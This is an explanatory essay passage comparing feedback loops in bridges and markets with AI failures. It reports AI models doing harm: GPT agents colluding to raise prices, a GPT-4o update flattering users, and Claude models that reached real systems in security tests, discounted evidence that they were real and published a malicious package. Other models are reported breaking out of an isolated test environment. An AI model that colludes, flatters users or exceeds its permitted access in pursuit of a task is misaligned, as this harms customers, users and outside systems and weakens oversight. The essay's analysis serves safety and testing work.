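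In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The agents were instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperating. They could communicate only through their prices, yet prices settled above the competitive level in all the main experiments.

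When the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79 times the cost of making the product. The competitive price was 1.47 times that cost, and a monopolist who owned both firms would have charged 1.92 times that cost.

The single-agent tests did not reveal the problem. The researchers had chosen GPT-4 because it did best when it ran a market alone. In all three of those runs, it found a nearly ideal price within 100 rounds. When they asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude with competitors, it said no. A careful seller could have run both checks and still ended up overcharging customers.

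Fish and colleagues also measured how each agent's price depended on both agents' prices in the previous round. With the instructions that led to the highest prices, an agent carried over about 0.48 of any deviation in its own price and added 0.10 of any deviation in its rival's. The loop gain estimated from their figures is about 0.59, so if both prices rose 10 cents above their usual level, both would be about 6 cents above it in the next round and 3 or 4 cents above it in the one after.

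This loop is therefore damped, and it settles at a high price. It resembles a self-confirming forecast more than a bridge deck that twists until it breaks. However, the estimate covers only the last 200 rounds, and the agents could have amplified each other's price changes earlier. The researchers also did not pair an agent with a rival whose price never changed, which would have cut the loop. The closest test paired an agent with a rival whose instructions mentioned that lower prices sell more, and the agent then charged less than it did against a copy of itself.

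The agents' notes to themselves formed another feedback loop, which had both good and bad effects. When the researchers replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent raised its next price slightly, and a sentence about undercutting the rival lowered it by about as much. But in markets with a single seller, the notes helped agents correct their mistakes. All 12 agents that kept their notes found the best price, compared with 6 of 12 whose notes the researchers erased each round.

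Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, extended the experiment to four firms and four inexpensive models from different companies. With all four firms on the same model, Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopoly, Gemini agents 72% and DeepSeek agents 24%. GPT agents captured none, but only because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level and never settled. That drift is closer to an instability than anything in the two-firm markets. (Programs that react to one another can push prices down too, as in the US stock market crash of May 2010.)

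No market settled when two of its four agents were GPT. Mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, and mixed markets that included Claude were less collusive. A developer who tested four copies of its own model would therefore learn little about how that model behaves among competitors' models.

*Institutional AI* (2026) compared two ways to reduce collusion in a market where agents chose how much to sell. According to Lee's summary, forbidding collusion in the agents' instructions did not reduce it, but enforcement from outside did.

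## Failures recorded in deployed systems

Researchers can rerun a laboratory conversation or market with one part changed, but companies and regulators investigating a failure in real use usually have only the record of a single event. A recorded case resembles the Tacoma Narrows collapse only if the system passed fixed tests, its output changed its later input, its deviations grew, and there is good reason to think that breaking the feedback loop would have prevented the failure.

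### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On Sunday, April 27, after seeing how the model behaved, the staff changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

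OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to prompts, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, the developers added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. This weakening is comparable to a loss of damping in a bridge. User ratings probably added to the shift toward sycophancy.

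Before the release, the model generally did well on offline evaluations, which are fixed tests on prepared datasets, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small share of users who get the new version with those of other users, and the people who got it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend a long time talking to each new model, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem. Despite these concerns, OpenAI released the model because the users in the trial had responded well, and it now calls that the wrong decision.

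The A/B test suggests that closed-loop testing alone will not solve the problem. Real users were talking to the model and reacting to its replies, so the loop was closed, but the test still gave the wrong answer because it relied on signs of users' approval, which flattery can raise. For example, if users give a thumbs-up to 12% of flattering replies and 10% of frank ones, a model that flatters in 60% of its replies gets a thumbs-up for 11.2% of them, while one that flatters in 20% gets 10.4%. The test ranks the more sycophantic model higher, however many users take part.

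Feedback could have worked through the ratings or within conversations. In the ratings loop, people rate a model's replies, developers train the next model on those ratings, and people then rate that model. If each model flattered more than the last because people had rewarded flattery, the loop gain would be above 1. Ratings of earlier versions helped to shape the April update, but OpenAI withdrew it within days, so the record covers only one trip round the loop, with no second trip to compare it with.

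In the conversation loop, a flattering reply changes what the user writes next. OpenAI admitted in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. It later added that the memory feature can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the update responded to a *New York Times* article about a chatbot whose answers had sent people "spiraling". Such stories describe an effect that grows, but neither of OpenAI's accounts includes measurements of how conversations changed from beginning to end. The update was also in use for only about four days, while the process took weeks in other reported cases. Laboratory work on sycophancy makes the conversation loop plausible but does not show that it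 operated in this case.

A simpler explanation than feedback is that OpenAI trained the model to be too agreeable and had no test for it. Such a model would flatter users in its first reply, before any loop could form. A tester could have caught this by giving the model a fixed list of bad business plans and mistaken opinions and checking how often it praised them. This explanation fits the record at least as well as feedback does, and it is probably the better one for the flattery that users noticed within days.

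The rollback reversed every change at once, so it does not show whether either loop contributed to the failure. OpenAI could test the ratings loop by training the same update without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal and comparing the two models. It could test the conversation loop by taking a user's messages from late in a long conversation and giving them to the model in a new one, though the earlier flattery would already have influenced what the user wrote.

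OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. Behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a release even when A/B tests looked good. For some releases, volunteers would try the model first. A sycophancy test would probably catch another model that flatters from the start. OpenAI also planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight in how it uses feedback. That protection is less certain, because someone who has come to depend on flattery may stay satisfied for a long time.

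### The stock market crash of May 6, 2010

Automated trading is an older case, and its record is more detailed because exchanges log every transaction. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices were already well down when they fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated the crash. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints a long summary of their report.

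The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 of these contracts, each worth about $50,000 at the time, to protect its other investments. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% as many contracts as had been traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Pacing an order this way makes sense if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers.

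The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very quickly and rarely hold much for long. They soon began reselling. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they traded nearly 140,000 contracts while reducing their own holdings by about 2,000. The fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders accounted for about half of all trading. They traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, mostly passing the same contracts back and forth. Despite the high volume, hardly anyone was buying contracts to keep, and the price fell 1.7% in about 15 seconds.

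Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands *n* times within a minute, counting the original sale. One extra sale then adds *n* to the volume, and under its rule the program sells 0.09*n* more contracts in the next minute, so the loop gain is 0.09*n*. The table shows the effect of 100 extra sales.

| Times each contract changes hands | Loop gain | Extra sales in the fifth minute after |
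|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | none |
| 5 | 0.45 | 2 |
| 11 | 0.99 | 95 |
| 15 | 1.35 | 448 |

The official figures aren't enough to determine *n*. The program was aiming for 9% of total volume, so total volume should be about eleven times its sales, and that ratio is no evidence that the sales caused the volume.

A test on old market records would have missed this loop, since recorded volume doesn't rise when the program sells. It is not known whether the program had passed such a test. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, point out that analysts do not have the specifications of the trading programs active that day. The fund had sold as many contracts in one day before, using a combination of manual trading and several programs that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell on that occasion, compared with twenty minutes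 this time.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could enter, change and cancel orders during the halt, but no sales went through. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.

The fund's program sold about 35,000 contracts before the halt. After it, the program sold the remaining 40,000 or so by 2:51, nearly three times as fast, while the price was rising. The size of the order alone therefore cannot easily explain the earlier fall in price. The way traders were responding must have changed at around the time of the halt, so the crash is the strongest of these cases for the idea that cutting a feedback loop stopped a failure.

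Aldrich and colleagues suggest another possible reason for the recovery. As the crash began, reports of trades in SPY, a fund that follows the same index, started reaching the market later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to carry a label marking them as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust the data, then returned once the label explained the problem. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary and allow that the halt may also have been necessary.

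The halt at the CME interrupted the loop by stopping buyers and sellers together. But many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programs that stopped automatically when prices moved sharply. These separate stops protected each firm but reduced damping by taking potential buyers out of the market. Accenture's shares fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. Regulators responded with a trial rule that paused trading in a share everywhere for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes.

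### What set the crash off

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, disputed the emphasis on the fund's order, pointing out that it made up less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes and that more than half of it went through while the market was rising. CME Group had an interest in defending a customer and its own market, but its figures are still useful evidence. The 5% figure weakens the official account less than it seems to, because the program based its sales on the previous minute's volume. If volume jumps by 80% in a minute, a program selling 9% of the old volume is selling only 5% of the new. Even so, other sellers made at least 95% of the sales in those minutes, so the program was at most one part of the feedback loop.

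The main alternative to the feedback explanation is that the market was overloaded, like a beam under too much weight. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, used records of every account that traded the E-mini that week. The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and slower intermediaries never more than 1,500. Meanwhile, investors who were selling to change their positions sold about 30,000 more contracts than similar investors bought. On this view, once the intermediaries had taken as much as they were willing to hold, the price had to fall until someone else wanted to buy.

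Kirilenko and colleagues also found that high-frequency traders' holdings moved with prices in the same way during the crash as on the three days before. That weakens the popular explanation that their programs malfunctioned. It doesn't rule out feedback, since the deck at Tacoma had the same shape in a light wind as in a strong one. In a 2014 draft, they had described such a feedback loop. When prices are moving in one direction, fast programs take the last contracts at the best price before slower traders can. This makes prices more volatile, which uses up the next contracts sooner and leads the programs to act faster still. They concluded that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it, and they recommended short trading halts.

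Kyle and Obizhaeva (2012), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, compared the price falls in five crashes with those their model predicted from the amounts sold. The 2010 fall was larger than predicted, which they took as a sign that rapid selling makes temporary price falls worse. This counts against explaining the fall by the size of the order alone. The program sold quickly partly because it responded to trading volume, so overload and feedback may have acted together.

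Authorities later also blamed Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, whom they accused of spoofing, or placing large orders he did not intend to fill. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that he admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance in the market's orders on several days, including the day of the crash. The court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. Aldrich and colleagues think it highly unlikely that he caused the crash. In their data, imbalances among orders far from the current price were almost unrelated to later price movements. The data were consistent with the official explanation, a large and badly timed sale in an unsettled market.

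Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen proposed another cause, a break in the links between markets. Normally, if the E-mini becomes cheaper than the shares it represents, traders buy the contract and sell the shares, which spreads the selling over many more buyers. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen writes that this trade slowed before prices collapsed, and that the stocks where it failed first were the first to crash. They estimate that the fund lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million by selling in a market that had become cut off. In their paper, *The Flash Crash*, they call this evidence only "suggestive". If they are right, the link between markets was a form of damping, and once it broke, a market that had absorbed large orders before could become unstable without any change to the fund's program. Yueshen adds that the true cause of the crash is still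 not understood.

### Patrols that produce their own records

Predictive policing is a common example of harmful feedback in AI. A program sends patrols to the places with the most recorded crime, officers record the crimes they find there, and the program is updated with those records. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but old records show 51 crimes in one and 49 in the other. If the program always sends its only patrol to the district with more recorded crime, and only patrols add to the records, the first district's total might soon reach 81 while the second's stays at 49. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) proved in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that a program updated this way can keep sending officers to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rates.

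Field data are less alarming. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed arrests from an experiment in Los Angeles. Each day, officers were randomly assigned patrol areas chosen either by an algorithm or by human analysts. The proportions of arrests by racial and ethnic group did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. The algorithm's areas had more arrests, but not after adjustment for their higher crime rates. Brantingham and Mohler had a stake in the result because they had helped to found a company that sold such software, but random assignment makes the result harder to dismiss.

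This null result is good evidence against a large immediate effect on who was arrested, but weaker evidence about whether an effect grew over time. The algorithm and the analysts alternated days in the same districts, and patrols on both kinds of day added to the same crime records. If patrols had gradually distorted those records, the distortion would have affected both kinds of day, and comparing them would not have revealed it. To look for growth, researchers would need to use the algorithm in some districts for months and compare them with districts that never used it.

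The algorithm's input data may also have kept the loop gain low. The algorithm predicted burglaries and car thefts, which victims usually report themselves, so the record depends less on where officers are. If a program were trained on drug arrests, its data would depend much more on the patrols it directed. Ensign and colleagues also showed that a suitable correction to the input data can stop the runaway behaviour.

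### Claude models on the real internet

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. It had already disclosed three of them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a practice target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a setup error in the test environment had left a connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed.

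In each of these runs, a single copy of the model worked for 10 to 34 hours, and the result of each action became part of its next input, as in a feedback loop. But the model could reach real systems through a connection that was open before it did anything, so no small error had to grow first. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four separate runs after mistaking it for a fictional target with the same name. Each run started from scratch, so the most likely cause is something the runs shared, which was the company's name and the open connection. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

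The wrong setup better explains how the models reached real systems than why they did harm there. Anthropic at first treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, but it now also blames the models for discounting evidence that the systems were real and for pursuing their tasks recklessly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the testers deliberately gave it internet access. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

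One of Anthropic's experiments provides weak evidence of feedback. The researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the information it had received during the incident, piece by piece and without the rest of the transcript. The fresh copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Mythos 5's repeated statements that everything was simulated may therefore have influenced how it read new evidence. But the fresh copies also lacked the original instructions, which said there was no internet access, and those instructions could have had the same effect. Keeping the instructions and deleting only the model's reasoning would separate the two explanations.

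Another experiment is evidence against the idea that a growing false belief drove the attack. When the researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. If the belief had been the main cause, weakening it should have changed the model's behavior more.

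Anthropic's checks before release had not warned of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. When Anthropic built one, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models behaved similarly in about 30%. Anthropic had not prepared for this particular situation, just as the developers of driverless cars in California had not prepared for the construction closures their cars entered. A better selection of test situations could have included it.

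### The missing comparisons

Incident records leave out most of the loops that stay stable, because people rarely write a report when a user corrects a chatbot or a market absorbs an order. In the twelve months before the 2010 crash, traders made two other single-day sales of E-mini contracts that were at least as large, and neither is well known. Aldrich and colleagues also looked at August 9, 2011, when the CME handled more electronic messages than on any previous day. The market was under similar stress and prices followed a similar path for most of the same hour, but they did not suddenly collapse, so heavy automated trading in a stressed market is evidently not enough to cause a crash.

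A record can also be too coarse to show that a feedback loop became unstable. Someone who saw only the opening and closing prices for May 6, 2010, would not know that the flash crash had happened.

In an unusually broad search for similar incidents, Anthropic picked out 9.2 million of about 481 million transcripts for possible signs of internet access and had Claude review them. It found no other cases as severe as the four it already knew about. This suggests that such incidents are rare across all the company's runs, but it does not measure how often a model fails when it has real access and an impossible task. The 80% figure from the rebuilt exercise is a closer estimate of that rate, although the model was in a simulation and may have behaved differently because of it.

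The records also show little about what would have happened if the feedback loop had been cut. Anthropic could partly find out, because it had complete transcripts and could restart the model from any point with the evidence changed. OpenAI could do something similar by retraining its update without the thumbs signal, but it could not repeat the same week with the same users. Investigators cannot replay the market of May 6 without the five-second halt, because the traders and most of their programs left no instructions that could be run again.

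## Tests designed to set off feedback

Bridge engineers test whether a deck is unstable by putting a model of it in a wind tunnel, pushing it and letting go to see whether the motion grows or dies out. AI developers also have closed-loop tests, but few of these include a deliberate disturbance.

### A deck on springs

In this test, a section model sits on springs that let it tilt as the real deck would. The engineer sets a steady wind, tilts the model a few degrees, releases it and records the peak of each swing. If each peak is 0.95 times the one before, the loop gain is 0.95 and the motion dies out. The engineer repeats this at higher wind speeds until the ratio reaches 1, which marks the critical wind speed. The engineer also releases the model in still air to measure the structure's own damping. Any difference in damping when the wind is on comes from the air.

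The table shows roughly the results such a test would have given at Tacoma. The figures are for a deck released at a tilt of 5 degrees, calculated from the water-tunnel measurements of air forces and the structural damping of 0.54% described earlier.

| Wind | Each peak as a multiple of the last | Tilt after 20 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Still air | 0.97 | 2.5° |
| 21 mph | 0.93 | 1.1° |
| 26 mph | 0.98 | 3.3° |
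| 29 mph | 1.01 | 5.7° |
| 41 mph | 1.07 | 19° |

At 21 mph the twist dies out faster than in still air, so a test at that speed alone would suggest that wind makes the bridge safer. At 26 mph the deck is still stable but has lost most of its damping. An engineer who measures damping can therefore predict the instability before it occurs.

The section test in the 1941 report put the critical ratio of wind speed to the product of frequency and width at 4, and later studies have found values between 3.5 and 4.4, according to Song and colleagues. The investigators also tested a 1:234 scale model of the whole bridge, on which the deck would have been about 5 centimetres wide. This was a worse test than the section test because it gave no reasonable critical speed.

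Such tests can also reveal a weakness in an existing bridge. In the 1950s a section model of the Golden Gate Bridge, which had opened in 1937, twisted unstably in the wind tunnel. Engineers stiffened the bridge with a horizontal truss in about 1955, but Scanlan considered its stability only marginally acceptable even with the truss.

### Flutter derivatives

Testing a new model after every design change is slow. In 1948 an engineer tried to calculate the flutter at Tacoma from the theory of thin aircraft wings, which Scanlan calls a clear misapplication. Air flows smoothly round a thin wing but breaks away from the edges of a bridge deck. In *Airfoil and Bridge Deck Flutter Derivatives*, Scanlan and Tomko (1971) kept the form of the wing equations but measured the coefficients by letting models swing freely. They checked the method on a wing, for which theory gave the right answer, then published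 a short catalogue of coefficients for different deck shapes.

These numbers are called flutter derivatives. Each relates one kind of motion to one of the air forces it produces. The most important one for Tacoma, A₂*, relates the twisting force to the twisting speed θ′. For each metre of deck,

twisting force = ½ρB⁴ω × A₂* × θ′

where ρ is the density of air, B is the width of the deck and ω is 2π times the twisting frequency f. A₂* depends on the deck's shape and on the ratio U/(fB), where U is the wind speed. When it is negative, the air damps the twist, and when it is positive, the air feeds it.

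The structure's damping resists the twist with a force of 2ζωIθ′, where ζ is the damping ratio (0.0054 for 0.54%) and I is the deck's resistance to being set twisting, which depends on its mass and width. Flutter begins when the two forces are equal:

A₂* = 4ζI/(ρB⁴)

With the masses in Song and colleagues' simulation and a damping of 0.54%, this threshold is about 0.13. The engineer finds the ratio U/(fB) at which the measured A₂* reaches the threshold, then multiplies it by the real bridge's frequency and width to get the critical wind speed.

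This method measures the two halves of the loop separately. If the designers make the deck heavier or stiffer, they can redo the calculation without another wind test, but a change to the deck's shape requires new measurements. *Mark Ketchum's Bridge Aerodynamics Page* describes the same division, in which a wind-tunnel model supplies the aerodynamic properties of the shape, and a computer model supplies the mechanics and produces the final assessment.

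For a full bridge, engineers add up the forces along the span for dozens of natural patterns of vibration. Scanlan reports that two groups predicted the response of a 1:100 model of Japan's Akashi-Kaikyo Bridge to well within 10%. The comparison was with a model, though, and small models can't reproduce the turbulence around a full-size bridge. The method also assumes that the effects of small motions add up, which is only approximately true for a bridge deck. Still, Scanlan knew of no comparable collapse since 1940.

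Wind-tunnel tests are now routine, and the US government requires them for bridges built with federal money, according to WSDOT's *Lessons from the failure of a great machine*.

### The bridge that replaced it

The replacement bridge at Tacoma opened in October 1950 on the old piers, after years of wind-tunnel tests at the University of Washington. Its open trusses are 33 feet deep, or 1/85 of the centre span, compared with 1/350 for the girders that failed. According to STRUCTURE, the deck is 46 feet wide, with steel gratings to let air through that measure 33 inches wide between the lanes and 19 inches along the outer edges. The engineers also installed hydraulic dampers. Wind has never damaged the bridge, according to the American Society of Civil Engineers' page *Tacoma Narrows Bridges*.

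Apart from the gratings and dampers, the bridge is much like the one Eldridge proposed in 1938. We can't tell from its record how much each feature contributed, because the engineers added them all at once.

### The crowd on the Millennium Bridge

The force that moved London's Millennium Footbridge came from the people on it, so testing for wind could not have protected the bridge. Up to 2,000 people at a time were on it when it opened on June 10, 2000. It swayed sideways so much that many of them had to hold on to the balustrades, and it closed two days later. *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, an Ingenia article by two engineers from Arup, which designed the bridge, reports that the vertical movements were as predicted. A crowd had made the Auckland Harbour Bridge sway in 1975, but nobody had measured the sideways force that walkers exert on a moving deck, so the designers had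 no figure to use.

That summer Arup tested people walking on moving platforms, then on the bridge itself. The average sideways force per walker turned out to be proportional to the sideways speed of the deck:

F = kV

This force, like the twisting force at Tacoma, is zero when the deck is still, so measurements of people walking on a solid floor would not have revealed it.

Low and Burnton, in *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation*, give a formula for the number of walkers at which a bridge's damping falls to zero:

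N = 4πcfM/(μk)

Here c is the bridge's damping ratio, f is the frequency of the sway and M is the mass that takes part in it. The factor μ allows for the deck moving less near the ends of the span and is usually about 0.5. Low and Burnton, who also worked for Arup, put k at 300 newtons for each metre per second of deck speed. The fraction divides the bridge's damping by the damping each walker takes away. For example, a span with 1% damping, a frequency of 1 Hz and a mass of 100 tonnes could carry 83 walkers.

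Newland's *Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge* describes a test in which the organisers gradually added walkers to the north span. The sway increased only slightly until 166 people were walking on the span, which had room for perhaps 700. The sway then grew so violently that the organisers stopped the test.

Newland, who advised the trust that funded the bridge, calculates that damping falls in proportion to the number of walkers. With 83 people on the span, half of the damping had gone, but the sway still looked harmless and would have given little warning. Engineers who measured how quickly the deck settled after a push could have predicted the limit from a test with half that many people.

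Even above the critical number, the sway didn't always start at once. According to Low and Burnton, it sometimes seemed to need a trigger, possibly wind. An unstable system can therefore pass a closed-loop test if nothing disturbs it during the test.

Arup added damping because preventing the sway by stiffening alone would have required at least nine times the sideways stiffness. Contractors installed 37 viscous dampers, which work like a car's shock absorbers, and more than 50 tuned masses, which are weights on springs that absorb motion at a chosen frequency. Together they were meant to raise sideways damping from 1% or less to between 15% and 20%. In a test on January 30, 2002, a crowd of 2,000 people crossed the bridge three times at different speeds, and the accelerations were typically less than a sixth of the agreed limits.

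### Whether the walkers fell into step

Arup's engineers thought people found it more comfortable to walk in time with the sway, and that their matching steps then drove it. Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, argue that matching steps are a result of the instability. As people try to keep their balance on a moving deck, each adds a little negative damping on average, even if everyone walks at a different pace.

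Belykh and colleagues cite reports on about 30 bridges, few of which describe people walking in step. In the most thorough study, only about 20% of the crowd walked in time with the bridge. On the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol, a crowd set off two patterns of sway at once, neither at the average walking frequency. Belykh and colleagues also simulated three models of walking, and negative damping triggered the sway in all of them, including one in which people readily fell into step. Walkers add energy to the sway on average, but at some combinations of walking pace and bridge frequency, a walker takes energy out of it.

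The dispute does not undermine Arup's repair, because the engineers had measured the average force on the moving deck and could calculate the damping they needed without knowing exactly why people produced that force. But an inspector who waited for people to fall into step would have noticed the problem too late.

### Temporary barriers on the Humen Bridge

The Humen Bridge in southern China opened in 1997 and had no significant vibration from vortices until May 2020, according to Nicese, Marra and colleagues (2025). That month, workers replacing the bridge's slings put plastic barriers along both sides of the deck. The barriers were 1.2 metres high, as Global Times' *Vibrations won’t affect safety, durability of China's first large suspension bridge* reports. They made the deck less streamlined, and the bridge began to move in the wind.

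In a paper on how engineers controlled the movement, Zhao, Cui and colleagues (2022) identify the water-filled barriers as the direct cause. Smaller vibrations continued afterwards because the bridge's damping had fallen, and engineers reduced them by fitting a spoiler to the handrail. The movement came from vortex shedding, which limits itself, and experts said the bridge was safe. A wind test applies only to the shape that engineers tested, and a few plastic barriers were enough to change the bridge's shape. An AI developer who adds memory to a chatbot or rewrites its standing instructions may likewise need to repeat the closed-loop tests.

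### Simulated customers

The closest common AI counterpart to a wind-tunnel test of a model bridge deck is a test of a chatbot with a simulated user. τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark, tests customer-service agents on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. A language model plays a customer with a request, such as returning a lamp or changing a flight. The agent asks questions, looks up records and makes changes, and then a program checks whether the final database is correct. This tests the loop between the agent's replies and the customer's next message. But τ-bench scores the final result and does not measure whether mistakes grew or shrank along the way.

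Later benchmarks, such as ToolSandbox and UserBench, also rely on simulated users. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found no measurements of how faithfully these benchmarks' simulated users represent real people. They ran τ-bench's 165 tasks with 451 people playing the customer and compared the results with those from 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

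| Share of messages | People | Simulator based on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to a new approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once, while real customers often waited for the agent to ask. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. When the researchers told one simulator to behave more like the people in the study, some habits improved, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

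The study doesn't quite show that simulators make feedback look safer than it is. A simulated customer who calmly tries another approach may add damping, but so may a real customer who complains about a mistake instead of accepting it. The researchers also counted these behaviours across all messages, not just those after the agent had made an error, so the figures don't measure how people respond to errors.

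People often disagreed with the benchmark's scoring program. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program had marked as failures, and only partly successful or unsuccessful in 33% of those it had passed. Known faults in the benchmark may explain some of this disagreement.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that changing only the simulator raised the same agent's success rate on retail tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%. The researchers then gave people in four countries 18 tasks, three from each of six levels of difficulty. US participants succeeded 45.2% of the time, not far below the simulator's average of 50%, but at some levels of difficulty the simulator was further off, in both directions. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulator, and with 39.0% of people on tasks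 where it had succeeded with the simulator 60% of the time.

Part of the first gap may be luck. The researchers chose the hardest tasks from only five simulated runs, and an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task would fail all five about a third of the time. Luck is a less likely explanation for the differences between groups of people. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulator represented the second group less accurately. A test with one kind of simulated customer could therefore miss the people for whom the loop works worst.

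### Measuring drift without a push

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, came close to measuring damping in a conversation. They had small open models play customers on τ-bench and measured how far each model's predicted words drifted from those of GPT-4.1, which they used as a reference. They then compared the change in drift at each turn with the drift already present:

change in drift = a + b × current drift

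A negative b means large drifts tend to shrink. The loop's gain is 1 + b, so if b is −0.4, 60% of a deviation carries over to the next turn. Drift levelled off in all three models tested. For one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, reminding the model of its goal lowered the estimated resting level from 20.4 to 17.6.

This is encouraging, but it's weaker evidence of damping than it looks. An unusually high measurement tends to be followed by a lower one even if nothing pulls the conversation back. If half of the variation in the measurements is noise, a true gain of 0.9 will look like 0.45. A deliberate push avoids this problem, because researchers know its size and can average out the noise over many conversations. These conversations were also short, and GPT-4.1 stood in for real customers.

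### Several agents in a sandbox

Developers can also let several agents react to one another in a sandbox. In the experiments described earlier, this set off price rises, crowded queues and conflicts over shared files. Little published evidence shows that such results predict how agents behave after release, when they interact with other companies' models and older versions of themselves. In the pricing experiments, replacing some agents with another company's model changed the outcome.

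The Millennium Bridge tests suggest a way to make a sandbox more informative. Developers could add agents gradually, from two to four to eight, and disturb the group at each stage, for example by sending a burst of extra requests to the shared queue. If the queue takes longer to recover with each addition, they may be able to estimate the critical number of agents before reaching it. They couldn't estimate it from a single successful run with four agents, just as engineers could predict little about how the bridge would behave with 166 walkers from seeing it stay steady under 100.

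### Staged release and monitoring

In a staged release, a company gives a new system to a small share of users, then expands access if nothing goes wrong. This has a great advantage over simulation because the company can see how real users react. But the developers must measure the right thing. OpenAI failed to do this in its trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o, because it counted users' approval in the model's favour.

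A small trial is better at catching some loops than others. A loop within one person's conversations can operate at full strength even if only 1% of users have the new system. A loop that runs through a shared market, or through posts that everyone reads, may need many more users. If its gain is proportional to the number of users and would be 1.2 at full release, it is 0.012 in a 1% trial.

The length of the test also matters. A deviation that grows by 5% a day only doubles in two weeks but becomes 80 times as large in three months. A developer who stops the trial after two weeks might reasonably mistake the doubling for noise.

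Monitoring can continue for much longer than a test, but it does not push the system, so the developers have to wait for a disturbance. Crowds had made the Clifton Suspension Bridge move before, so the trust that runs it had instruments ready when people returned from Bristol's annual balloon festival. After the instruments recorded the instability, the trust began closing the bridge at the festival's busiest times. Monitoring worked well here because the trust knew which conditions were dangerous and could keep people off the bridge when those conditions recurred.

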